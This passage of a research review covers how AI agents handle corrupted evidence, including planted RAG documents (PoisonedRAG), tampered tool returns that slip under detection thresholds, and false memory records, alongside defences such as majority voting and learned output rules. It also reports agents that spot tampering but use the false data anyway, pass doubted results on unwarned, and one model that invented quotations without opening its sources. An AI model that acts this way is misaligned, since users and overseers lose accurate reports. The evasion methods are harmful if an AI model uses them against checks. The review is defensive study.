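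When the proxy corrupted every suitable return, blind compliance fell to zero for all three methods. But agents still checked and then adopted the false answer in 3–38% of the runs that the corruption reached, depending on the method and kind of task. A developer who tracked only blind compliance would have missed these failures. The highest figures come from a set of only 13 tasks.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the evidence. Tao and Yin wrote 24 questions about public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, and corrupted the result of the first lookup. The agent gave the false answer to all 24. It then either reviewed its earlier work or started again, twice for each question, with a new lookup each time. When the new lookup was correct, 47 of 48 reviews and all 48 retries succeeded, but every review and retry failed when it was corrupted.

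The rows were intact and other calculations still worked, so the agent could have found the answer another way, for example by dividing a sum by a count to check a corrupted average. It never did this when the new lookup was corrupted. The experiment's instructions were to consider one new result, and the agent made no further checks.

A related test shows how an experiment can make agents look more careful than they are. Each lookup returned one number in three formats. The agent answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly at the first attempt when the proxy altered only one format, and none when it altered all three.

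Persistent errors can make a tool worse than no tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100:

| What the searches returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| A wrong page first, then relevant pages | 39.1 | Not tested in this form |
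| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Wrong pages every time | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Not all of the low scores in the last row reflect false beliefs. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, so it often seems to have run out of steps while still searching.

The team also added a filter that repeated each query and rejected inconsistent results. Under heavy corruption, it rejected nearly all the wrong results that Qwen received, but Qwen's answers improved only a little because the model had to rely on its memory instead. The filter made Llama-3.1-8B's answers worse. An agent that rejects the wrong lease cannot rely on memory, so it needs another source.

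Such a filter also lets through errors that are the same every time. In the team's calculator test, the faulty calculator always gave the same wrong result when a sum was repeated. Qwen answered 83% of the problems correctly with a working calculator, 52% without any calculated results and 14% with the faulty calculator.

### Good evidence that does not reach the answer

Some agents obtain the right value and still give a wrong answer. About a third of the RITE runs in which the agent noticed an error and repeated the call ended in failure. Zhang and colleagues read some of the failed runs to find out why. One agent recovered the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period the question was about and chose the wrong comment. Another merged two topics although it was instructed to pick one. Others used a corrected user profile but added claims about viewing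 habits that no tool had returned. Zhang and colleagues do not count how often each mistake occurred, and such mistakes could also happen in a run without a fault.

Making an agent check more often does not remove this problem. Zhang and colleagues tried an extra verification step in RITE. With this step, GLM-5.2 repeated calls more than three times as often, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not complete more tasks than without it.

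A second look can also disrupt work that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested this with a small model, Qwen3-14B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation. They continued each run from the same point both with and without an extra look at the surroundings. When the agent had just received an out-of-date observation, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures across 106 tasks. When the observation was correct, it turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. Both net effects could be due to chance, but an average alone would not show that outcomes changed in both directions.

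One of their comparisons suggests that better evidence may not be the only reason a second look helps. On 67 tasks with a stale observation, an extra look four actions later raised success by 13.4 percentage points, while asking the agent to reconsider its plan without looking raised it by 1.5. When the harness carried out the extra look but hid the result from the agent, success still rose by 10.4 points. Eight of the ten runs that the full look rescued also succeeded with the result hidden.

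The interruption itself may have made the agent change course. Because only one observation was stale, the agent could also have learned the true state from its next ordinary action. Neither effect would help an agent whose later evidence is also wrong. In Tao and Yin's experiment with public tables, every review or retry that received another corrupted lookup failed.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a small program to predict whether an extra look would improve the outcome. Across 300 test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3% and never intervened after a correct observation. A simpler program that reacted only to signs of an error raised it by 2 percentage points with about as many interventions, so it remains uncertain whether predicting the outcome works better.

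### Correct answers without a warning

An agent can also get past a fault without mentioning it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts with successful runs on HotpotQA. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, using six kinds of alteration, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. This produced 3,175 altered runs across three models.

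Of the runs that the team judged, 87.5% still ended in the correct answer, but in most of these (54.8% of all judged runs) the agent never acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered 94–98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71–78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when a fluent passage was wrong.

The conditions favoured recovery because the agents started from runs that had succeeded and every later tool call was sound. The models may also have known some of the answers, since GPT-4o did well on HotpotQA without any evidence. The high recovery rate is consistent with both Qwen's small loss when only its first search was wrong and the collapse when every search was wrong.

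Recovering from a bad source without reporting it can be a sign of robustness, since an agent that reads several sources and gives little weight to a bad one has done its job. Few lawyers want a note about every irrelevant file a search returns. Agents in Kraishan's experiments already treated about a quarter of correct results as problems, so asking them to report more could make useful warnings harder to notice.

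But if the agent doesn't report an error, the error can remain. Suppose the agent finds the correct rent in the lease and writes an accurate memo without mentioning that the firm's database has £67,000. The next invoice may use the database figure. The lawyer also cannot tell whether the agent compared the two figures or just happened to read the lease last.

Which view is right depends on whether anyone else will rely on the faulty source. A stray search result affects only the current job, but a wrong entry in a shared database can affect many others, so someone needs to know about it. The agent could record the discrepancy in a log without interrupting the lawyer. The 54.8% figure does not separate harmless silence from silence that matters.

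### What makes a second source independent

Tao and Yin distinguish three ways in which new evidence can be independent: the agent did not copy it from the corrupted return, a new action produced it, or it comes from a different source. ToxicBench's definition of a fresh check requires only the first two. None of the 133 tasks in its original set offered a separate source, so a successful check could not rule out an error in the source table. RITE has a similar limit, because it is designed so that calling the original tool again gives access to sound data.

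Together, the experiments suggest that a second look helps only if its evidence does not share the first one's fault. It need not always come from a different source. Opus avoided emptying the production database by rereading the same file, because the file was correct and only the copy in its context was out of date. How far the agent has to go depends on where the fault is:

| Where the fault is | Example | What could expose it |
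|---|---|---|
| The copy in the context | The rent changed after the agent read it | Reading the same record again |
| A single tool return | One lookup gave the wrong rent | Repeating the lookup |
| Every return from one tool | The lookup always attaches another tenant's rent | Reading the underlying records another way |
| The underlying record | Someone typed the wrong rent into the database | The signed lease, or the landlord |

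An agent rarely knows in advance which of these it faces. Repeating the lookup is usually the easiest check, and a different answer is a clear sign that something is wrong. But if the database returns £67,000 twice, the agent has ruled out little more than a temporary error. It has to open the lease to find out whether the record is wrong, and if the search has returned the other company's lease, that comparison will mislead it too.

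## Experiments in which an attacker chooses the false content

An attacker can look for a false figure that passes the agent's checks, so a check that catches most accidental faults may catch none of the attacker's false figures.

Suppose the law firm's software flags any rent more than 15% away from the firm's own estimate of £50,000. A scanner might misread the true rent of £48,000 as £4,800, £18,000, £43,000 or £480,000. The check catches all of these except £43,000, so if the four errors are equally common, it catches 75% of misreadings. An attacker who wants to understate the rent can use £43,000 every time, and the check will never catch it.

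More generally, let p(f) be the share of accidental faults that are of type f, and h(f) the probability that the check flags that type. Then:

hit rate on accidents = Σ p(f) h(f)

hit rate against an informed attacker = min h(f), over the faults that serve the attacker's purpose

The first is an average and the second is a minimum, so the first does not predict the second. The attacker still has to know or guess how the check works, and the faults that pass may do less harm than the ones that don't, so a check can limit the damage even if it never raises an alarm.

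### False data and hidden instructions

Much security research on agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text the agent will read, such as an order to forward the user's files. An attacker can also plant false data, which contains no command. For example, if an attacker changes the rent in a lease, a lawyer's agent does exactly what the lawyer asked, but uses the false rent.

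Defences against hidden commands can miss false data. One such defence, CaMeL, plans an agent's tool calls from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot change the plan. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rates CaMeL as fully effective against injected commands but not against content that distorts the agent's judgement. If the plan is to copy the rent from a document into a memo, and the document gives a false rent, the agent follows the plan and puts the false rent in the memo.

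Qu and colleagues also propose a standard for an agent's judgement:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, J is its decision, and δ is added text that does not change the right answer. For example, δ could be a sentence added to a research paper that praises the paper, which should not affect an agent's review. The standard covers flattery and slant but not a false rent figure in a lease, because even a perfect reader of the altered lease would report the false figure.

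### False texts in a document collection

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on planted documents. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it, for instance that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. In the harder version, the attacker cannot read the document collection or send queries to the search software or the model. To succeed, a planted text must be among the passages that the search returns for the question, and it must lead the model to give the false answer.

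When an attacker planted five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million genuine ones, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. Paraphrasing and a filter for unnatural text did not stop the attack. An attacker could plant texts by editing Wikipedia or setting up websites, and an insider could add them to a company's private files.

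Researchers disagree about how many false passages an attacker needs among those the model reads. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the PoisonedRAG attack works only when false passages outnumber those with the correct answer, and proposes an attack that it presents as more practical. But *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that one false passage can be enough. In its experiments, two small models read ten passages together, one of them false, and gave the attacker's answer to 76–80% of questions about recent news and 37–38% of general questions. These models are old, and newer ones may weigh conflicting passages better.

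### Altered tool returns

An attacker who controls a tool, or the connection between the tool and the agent, can change what the agent reads without touching the underlying records. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models acting as investment advisers. Each model advised 10 clients over 23 turns. At each turn it could look up figures for 10 shares and read news headlines before recommending a few of the shares.

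The team ran every conversation twice, once with correct data and once with false data. For the false data, they inverted the shares' risk scores, which run from 1 (safe) to 5 (speculative), so that Tesla went from 5 to 1. They also changed volatility and expected returns to match the false scores and added supporting headlines. An accident would rarely alter several related figures so consistently. An agent that compared the risk score with the volatility would have found that they agreed.

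Agents did not explicitly question the data's reliability in any of the 1,563 turns with false data. When an agent cited the risk score of a share that it had recommended only when given false data, it repeated the false score 80% of the time. A standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, falling from 0.744 to 0.723 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That measure scores the general merit of each share and does not account for how much risk the client accepts, so a developer who relied on it would have seen almost nothing wrong.

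The experiment also shows how a check can work on crude tampering and fail on careful tampering. The team compared each risk score from the tool, r̂ᵢ, with the score in a trusted list, rᵢ, and flagged the turn if

max |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ| > 1.

This caught every turn with inverted scores, for all seven models. The team then changed scores by at most one step, adjusted the other figures by less and left out the false headlines. The check could no longer catch anything, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave worse advice:

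| What the tools returned | Turns with a share too risky for the client | Average excess risk, in steps | Difference from the lists in a clean run (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 78.3% | 1.38 | 0.174 |
| Scores changed by at most one step | 93.9% | 1.55 | 0.233 |
| Inverted scores and false headlines | 92.6% | 1.65 | 0.384 |

Excess risk is the number of steps by which the riskiest recommended share exceeded the client's limit. The last column measures how much the recommended shares and their order differed from those in a clean run.

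Wu and colleagues say, based on the last column, that the small changes had 61% of the effect of the full attack. This overstates the effect on the lists, because the lists from two clean runs already differed by 0.174, and subtracting that from both figures leaves 28%. The excess risk supports the claim better, since the small changes caused 61% of the increase. They also describe false headlines alone as an effective attack, but those made the lists differ by only 0.176, hardly more than between two clean runs.

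Requiring an exact match with the trusted list would have caught the one-step changes. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the tool had a newer rating than the list, which is a reason to allow some tolerance. A developer who trusts the list that much could instead give the agent its ratings directly.

Another check, which needs no trusted list, flags a share whose score changes between one turn and the next. If an attacker alters each turn independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two consecutive turns is false is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5, and the check flagged 56% of turns in the test with that value. When the attacker altered every turn, the score never changed and the check caught nothing. The check is therefore better at catching intermittent faults than constant ones, and an attacker can evade it by altering every turn.

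### Advisers that detected tampering and used the data anyway

Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the inverted scores in about five of 230 turns, but it accepted the numbers over what it knew about the shares. A later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, added a cross-check against a model's own knowledge. The check flagged the false data in 99–100% of turns for one leading model, but that model's recommendations were no better suited to the clients overall. Tao and Yin cite this work as evidence that detecting contamination does not necessarily improve an agent's advice.

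These are famous companies and the model could tell that the scores were wrong, so lack of knowledge is not a full explanation. The agent's instructions may have contributed, because in the original experiment they required it to call at least one tool and to recommend only shares from the tool's results. Room for improvement was also limited, since with only ten shares to choose from, the models recommended something too risky in 46–78% of turns even with correct data.

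Asking the agent to verify its own work also failed, because it reread the same false data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that prompts asking for verification worked better. Agents adopted fewer false results from web searches, other agents and code, and largely kept their accuracy when the results were correct. In some of those tasks the model could answer correctly without the tool, so it had something to compare the result with. But agents sometimes doubted a result in their reasoning and still passed it on to the user without a warning.

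Wu and colleagues argue that the models detect tampering internally but do not act on it. They compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B when it read correct, inverted and randomly shuffled risk scores, and found that inversion and shuffling changed it in different ways. This is weak evidence of detection, because inverted and shuffled scores have different patterns, and a model could process them differently without detecting that either is false. Directly adjusting the internal activity recovered less than 6% of the lost safety.

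Someone has to decide what happens after an alarm. If software gives the model both the warning and the false score, the model may still use the score. Withholding the score prevents this. *Sell Me This Stock* recommends using data that the agent cannot influence to check whether the advice suits the client.

### False records in memory

An attacker might write a false record into an agent's stored memory, or give the agent false data that it then saves. If the Alder Court agent saves a false rent, it may use that rent next month in a job where it never opens the altered file.

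There is less evidence on false facts in memory than on false documents or tool returns. The advisers that Wu and colleagues tested stored each client's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent recommendations. When tools returned false data, the stored profiles differed from those in the clean sessions. But when only the memory was contaminated, Claude's recommendations differed from those in a clean run by 0.186, compared with 0.174 between two clean runs. False data in the current turn was enough to produce nearly all the unsuitable recommendations. However, the memory held only a few fields with fixed options, and free text would let an attacker insert a wider range of false content.

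*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tests seven leading models in 105 scenarios with stored notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost. The notes influenced tool calls they did not apply to. No attacker was involved, but the result suggests that an attacker could steer an agent with a note that is true but irrelevant to the task, which a check for false statements would miss.

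Finding the record that caused a bad action is also hard, since an agent may read several before it acts. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that existing defences filter records or track their provenance but do not trace a bad action to a particular record. Its method starts by changing one retrieved record at a time and comparing what the agent does. Another approach is to admit only signed records. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports that software outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records in a test with planted commands.

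### Letting each passage vote

A system can also limit the harm from false passages without recognising them. In RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, the model answers the question from each passage separately. Software then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

Suppose the winning answer has A votes, the runner-up has B, and an attacker can alter at most k passages. Altering one passage can at worst take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The attacker therefore cannot change the winner if

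A − B > 2k.

With ten passages split 8 to 2, the lead is six:

| Altered passages (k) | 2k | Worst possible count | Is the winner safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 5 to 5 | No |

A working system can count only the votes cast after any tampering, but the same reasoning applies in reverse. If the count is 8 to 2 and an attacker has altered at most two passages, the original passages would have favored the same answer by at least 6 to 4. Xiang and colleagues instead count only the untouched passages and require a lead greater than k, the number of altered passages, which gives the same result here. If the attacker alters two of the eight winning passages, the untouched ones split 6 to 2, and the lead of four is greater than two. If the attacker alters three, they split 5 to 2, and the lead of three is too small because it only equals k.

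Majority voting does not work for free-text answers, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the common keywords and has the model write a final answer from those alone.

The team could prove that the system would answer 69–71% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. This guarantee applies to faults an attacker chooses because it covers the worst case and does not depend on which attacks the team tried. For short free-text answers, the proof covered only 26–38% of questions. The system did better against actual false passages, which produced the attacker's answer to 3–15% of these questions, compared with 37–80% without the system. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long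 as ordinary RAG.

### When a vote gives no protection

The proof depends on a limit on k, which has to come from knowing who can add or change documents because it can't be determined from the votes. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker planted five texts per question. If all five reached a set of ten passages, they could match or outnumber the genuine ones. Xiang and colleagues could not guarantee any answers when five of ten passages were altered.

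Reading passages separately keeps one from affecting how the model reads another, but it does not make their contents independent. If six websites copy a figure from one altered press release, that one alteration changes six votes, and k is six. Repeated answers from one passage are not independent evidence either. In an experiment in *FinVeriQA* (2026), a model answers five times from a passage with one wrong number, and the majority answer serves as a measure of confidence. Agreement among the five answers shows that the model reads the passage consistently, which it could do whether the number is right or wrong.

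The bound also depends on agreement among the unaltered passages, and it applies even if the answer they agree on is wrong. If a search for the lease of Alder Court Dental Ltd returns eight passages from the other company's lease and two from the right one, the wrong notice period could win the vote 8 to 2. Altering two passages would not change that result, and the lawyer would get the wrong answer.

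Some questions, such as the total rent under two leases, need facts from several documents. No single passage can answer them, and Xiang and colleagues did not test them. Other questions have their answer in only one place. If one passage gives the client's rent and the other nine don't mention it, the vote is 1 to 0. The vote is safe against one altered passage only if the lead is at least three, so an attacker who changes the passage containing the rent decides the answer.

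## Software checks on content, outside the model

A model points out bad data more often when something prompts it to look. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman gave Claude Haiku 4.5 raw data files to prepare that contained hidden problems, such as unconverted units or gaps in coverage. The model mentioned about 74% of the problems by default and 90% when the surrounding program asked about hazards. Having the model criticise its own result and try again contributed only about 6% of the improvement.

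Ordinary code can apply the same test to every document or tool output, at any step of a job. It can inspect each one before the model reads it, then withhold it or pass it on with a warning. But code compares only what a developer has specified, so a check is limited by the information it is given.

### Five kinds of check on one lease

The table lists five kinds of check, starting with the one that needs the least information, and applies each to three faulty inputs for the Alder Court job.

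| Check | Information it needs | The other company's lease | The client's 2019 lease, without the 2024 changes | The right lease, with the £48,000 rent misread as £43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The fields a return should have | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Valid range | The values each field can take | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Request against return | An identifier that appears in both | Catches it if both have a client number | Catches it only if the request specifies the version | Misses it |
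| Agreement with earlier values | A stored value that is correct | Catches it if the store holds the client's rent | Catches it only if a stored value changed in 2024 | Catches it if the store holds the rent |
| Grader model | The question and a standard for judging passages | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |

A format check compares a tool's output with a schema, which lists the expected fields and the type of data in each. Many tools return little that such a check can test. The *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey* examined the code of 22 popular servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Eighteen returned only text, and ten of those had turned structured data into prose or a similar layout. A tool can also break its own schema when nothing is wrong with the data. In a post on Apple's developer site, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*,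 a user reported a tool that declared an output format but left out the structured data, so a strict check would reject all of its output.

A range check would catch a rent of £48 a year but not one of £43,000, and it is no help with mix-ups.

The most direct test for a mix-up is to compare what the agent requested with what it received. If the agent requests the lease for client 4417, code can check that the returned record has that number. If a bad search or a crossed connection returns the lease for Alder Court Dental Care Ltd instead, the check catches it because that company has a different number. This works only if the request includes the number and the returned number comes from the stored record, since some tools could copy it from the request. The check also misses the error if somebody filed Alder Court's lease under client 4417, because the numbers will match.

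Names are harder to compare than numbers. If the task concerns Alder Court Dental Ltd, an exact comparison would reject a lease made out to "Alder Court Dental Limited", while one that tolerates extra words would accept a lease made out to "Alder Court Dental Care Ltd", which may be a different company.

A check that compares names and client numbers won't catch an outdated document that belongs to the right client. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) builds test documents that are outdated in this way. One question asks about the 2018 edition of a carbon accounting standard, and the misleading document describes the 2006 edition. The document matches the question's keywords, so a check can catch it only by comparing editions, which is possible because the question gives the year.

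### Comparing a return with what the system already holds

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, test returns against a store of values that the system has already accepted. Each tool has a condition Q that its results must meet. If S is the store and r is the new return, the software accepts r only if

Q(S, r) is true and r is well formed.

The software adds accepted tool outputs to the store and discards rejected ones before the model can use them. A similar condition must hold before the agent can call a tool.

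On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real tool servers, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 57.0% of tasks with both conditions in place. The rate fell to 46.2% without the condition on returns and to 52.5% without the condition on calls. Simple checks may account for much of this benefit. ToolGate rejected 11.8% of calls because of what they returned, and more than half of those returns were empty. Only 1.8% of calls failed because the result was inconsistent with the store.

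Checking new values against stored ones also favours whichever value arrives first. If an email has already supplied the correct rent of £48,000, the software can reject the incorrect £67,000 from the database. But if the database figure arrives first, the software stores it and later rejects the correct figure from the lease. The software would also treat a genuine rent increase as an error.

Some comparisons can't be settled immediately. For example, after an agent saves an amended lease, the document system may show the old version for a few seconds. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore lets its checks return "true", "false" or "unknown". An overly strict check makes the agent repeat an action that has already worked, while an incomplete one can accept a partly finished job.

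### Models that grade passages

Fixed rules cannot judge whether a page of prose answers a question, so some systems give that job to a separate model. An early example comes from Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They trained a small language model to score each retrieved passage from −1 to 1 for relevance to the question. In their test on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the scores led to one of three verdicts:

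- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above 0.59. The system keeps the relevant parts of the passages.
- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below −0.99. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. The system combines the passages with a web search.

The team added the "ambiguous" verdict because an early version without it was too sensitive to the grader's mistakes. The grader judged the search results correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0–64.7% for ChatGPT at the time. With one of the models the team tested, the whole system raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9%.

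Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with free components and got a similar gain, from 51.4% to 54.4%. Yalavarthi also measured how much each word contributed to the grader's score in nine examples and found that names mattered most. When the question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of his biography and lowered the score of a passage about mitochondria. Nine examples is a small sample, and none of them tests nearly identical names. But a grader that works this way would be unlikely to reject the other company's lease, which contains every word of the client's name.

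Matching names also worked poorly on other subjects. On science questions, which seldom name a person, the grader called 88.3% of cases ambiguous. A "correct" verdict did not guarantee a correct answer either. It was the grader's most common verdict on questions about people's religion, but the system answered only 5% of those questions correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer.

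Training can improve small graders. In *Lightweight Relevance Grader in RAG*, Jeong (2025) trained a model with about one billion parameters, raising its precision (the share of documents it marked relevant that were relevant) from 13% to 78%. This matched the precision of a model about 70 times larger, but almost a quarter of the documents the small model marked relevant were still irrelevant.

More recent systems often collect several judgments from one grader, or use several graders with different roles. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether the extra work helps. They gave five openly available models the same questions and candidate documents, and varied only how a grader chose which documents to pass on. Scoring each document's relevance once, from 0 to 5, improved the models' average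 accuracy on all three benchmarks. Averaging three scores per document tripled the grading calls and added no reliable gain.

The gains were small when documents described different entities with the same name. On RAMDocs, a benchmark of such cases, giving each document a single score raised accuracy from 21.6% to 22.8% for Llama-3.1-70B and lowered it from 14.6% to 14.2% for Qwen3-8B. The benchmark left little room for improvement because more than half of its document sets were small enough to fit in the model's input whole, and a correct document usually came first anyway.

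A controlled test with Mistral-7B separates the kinds of bad passage more cleanly. Lee and colleagues mixed the evidence for 500 trivia questions with five misleading passages per question:

| Misleading passages | Accuracy without a grader | Accuracy with one relevance score per document |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for other questions | 71.4% | 78.2% |
| Text supporting a plausible wrong answer | 41.6% | 47.8% |

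Grading helped by a similar amount in both cases, but plausible wrong passages still did far more damage than unrelated ones. This kind of grader also only ranks documents, so if the search returns only the other company's lease, that lease gets the top score and goes to the model.

Graders for tool returns can have more specific instructions. The grader in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) passes a result only if it meets the step's objective, the tool's inputs match the user's intent, the call ran without error, and the result follows any business rules. *ACCORD* (2026) comes closer to the lawyer's problem. Its checking model looks for ambiguous references, such as which "John" the user meant. If the agent's log doesn't show that the agent settled the question, the checker looks up the answer itself and rejects the agent's action only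 if it finds a conflict. Unlike a relevance score, these instructions would give a checker a reason to look up both Alder Court companies.

### Rules learned from normal runs

Writing rules by hand for hundreds of tools is slow. In *Outcome Monitors*, from August 2026, Panthi and Abdelfattah have software learn them from runs in which nothing went wrong. For each tool, the software records which fields always appear and what type of data they hold. It then looks for patterns that hold in every recorded run:

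- A field in the result always equals the same field in the request, such as a flight number. The software needs at least two examples.
- A number is always positive, in at least three examples.
- A field such as a currency or status takes only a few values, in at least four examples.
- Two numbers always fit one formula, y = αx + β, in at least four examples with three or more different values.
- One date never falls after another, in at least two examples.

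The software took under two seconds to build 15,041 rules from 400 normal runs of ToolMaze tasks, and it did not use a language model. The rules for each task came only from runs of other tasks. Other rules came from published schemas for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and from the order database in τ-bench.

When a tool's output breaks a rule, the agent still receives it, but with a notice attached. In one case, a weather tool returned the temperature as text instead of a whole number. The notice marked the result as inconsistent and gave the tool, the field, the expected type and the type received. It also listed the original tool and a replacement forecast service as options for recovery. The agent could ignore the notice.

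Four models each attempted 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, both with and without the notices. With the notices, completions rose from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). The notices turned 62 failures into successes and seven successes into failures. A fifth model improved from 5 to 20 of 80 tasks. The instructions in both conditions already told the agents to examine tool outputs for odd values, so the notices helped beyond that general instruction.

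The notices also did better than a second model that reviewed each tool call before it ran. On another 80 tasks with two models, completions rose from 29 to 53 of 160 with the notices and to 35 with the reviewer. The notices added 7% to the cost, while the reviewer added 498%. However, the reviewer received only the agent's requests, not the tool outputs, so it had less chance of spotting a faulty output.

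The benefit of notices depended on whether the fault kept agents from finishing the task. In τ-bench, notices about an invalid order status raised one model's completions from 6 to 20 of 50, while notices about payments that did not add up left its completions unchanged at 35 of 50. In the main AppWorld test, agents completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without notices, mostly because the faults had not stopped them.

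### Which part of the notice helped

Panthi and Abdelfattah then varied the notice on 57 tasks with two models, for 114 runs per version. One version explained the broken rule, and another replaced that explanation with a general caution. Both listed the recovery tools. Agents completed 40 runs with the explanation and 43 with the caution, which is not a detectable difference.

In a further test, agents completed 29 runs with no notice, 30 with only a caution, and 43 with a caution and the list. The team concludes that the list produced the gain. None of the 270 tool descriptions includes a substitute, so the notice gave agents information they would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

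The conclusion is limited because the caution in that further test appeared on every tool return, sound or faulty, so it could not help an agent tell which return to doubt. A caution without a list might help more if it appeared only when a return broke a rule, but the experiment did not test this. The tests were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the explanation, since they could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

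Still, the result fits the earlier finding that agents often doubt a value without getting a better one. An agent warned only that the lease "may be unreliable" has to work out what to do next, unless the notice includes a next step, such as looking up the lease by client number.

### The right steps on the wrong document

Code can also inspect what an agent did instead of what it received. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, August 2026) studies such checks at the chipmaker Infineon, where agents extract values such as supply voltages from electronic component datasheets. It reports that one model passed the study's accuracy test without opening a datasheet. A setting meant to guarantee well-formed answers had kept the model from calling tools, and it supplied correct values with invented quotations.

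The team wrote two rules that check the log of tool calls. One flags a run in which the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags a run in which it navigated but never used the text search or the table extractor, the tools it would need for a second look. To test the rules, the team withheld one or the other set of tools in 50 runs and set the answers to correct values. The rules flagged all 50 runs, which was guaranteed because they flag any run that doesn't use the withheld tools.

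The rules raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. The runs repeated the same 25 questions, so Ye and Lin calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per question. Every run had used a search or table tool at least once. The second rule therefore responds only to a drastic failure, and its lack of false alarms is little evidence of how well it would catch a subtle one.

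In a decoy test, Ye and Lin kept every tool working but made each call return text from the datasheet of an unrelated motor driver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each got 25 questions about other components. The agent declined to answer in 44 of the 50 runs. In the other six it copied a value from the motor driver's datasheet, and all six answers were wrong. In one, Claude answered a question about a light sensor's operating temperature by copying a row from the motor driver's table word for word. Neither rule could flag these runs, because the agents had opened and searched the document.

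The 44 refusals are encouraging, but a motor driver is very different from a light sensor or a barometer. A datasheet for the next model in the same sensor family would be a harder test, and closer to the case of two companies with nearly the same name.

Another check looks for the agent's quotation in the document it was supposed to read. Eleven of the decoy runs included a quotation, and none of the quotations appeared in the right datasheet, so this check would have flagged all 11. But five of those agents had declined to answer, and the check cannot distinguish them from the six that gave a wrong value. It can also reject an honest paraphrase. The main limitation is that it needs the right document and a reliable way to identify it. Given the client's lease, code would find that the other company's notice clause is not in it, but a system that can find the client's lease could simply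 give it to the agent.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

The main objection to rules is that they catch only the faults someone anticipated. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this with eight kinds of fault, based on Wu's record of silent failures in a personal assistant and written by someone who had not seen the rules. The rules caught about 80% of ToolMaze's own faults but only about 46% of these. They caught none of the eight cases of truncated data in one model's runs, and only one of nine in which a reference number had changed, the fault most like a mix-up.

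Panthi and Abdelfattah acknowledge this limit and call detection beyond the rules an open problem. Their results also show that task success scores can hide these failures. In the runs without notices, the false value reached a later tool call or the final answer in about one in five of the cases the team could trace, and roughly two thirds of those runs still counted as successes.

The objection is weaker for some rules than for others. A developer who requires the client number in a return to match the one in the request has to foresee that the numbers might differ, but not how that would happen. For example, comparing user identifiers would have caught the ChatGPT mix-up of 2023 whatever its cause.

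Rules also raise false alarms when a tool changes. A page on a format change in the Model Context Protocol warns that older clients may reject valid returns in the new format, and requires servers to send a text copy as well. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their software on recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of the responses. Of those flags, 62% were for an unexpected field, which is often harmless. On ToolMaze tasks without faults, 1.39% of returns triggered a false alarm, but because an agent sees many returns in a job, 14 of 114 runs contained at least one.

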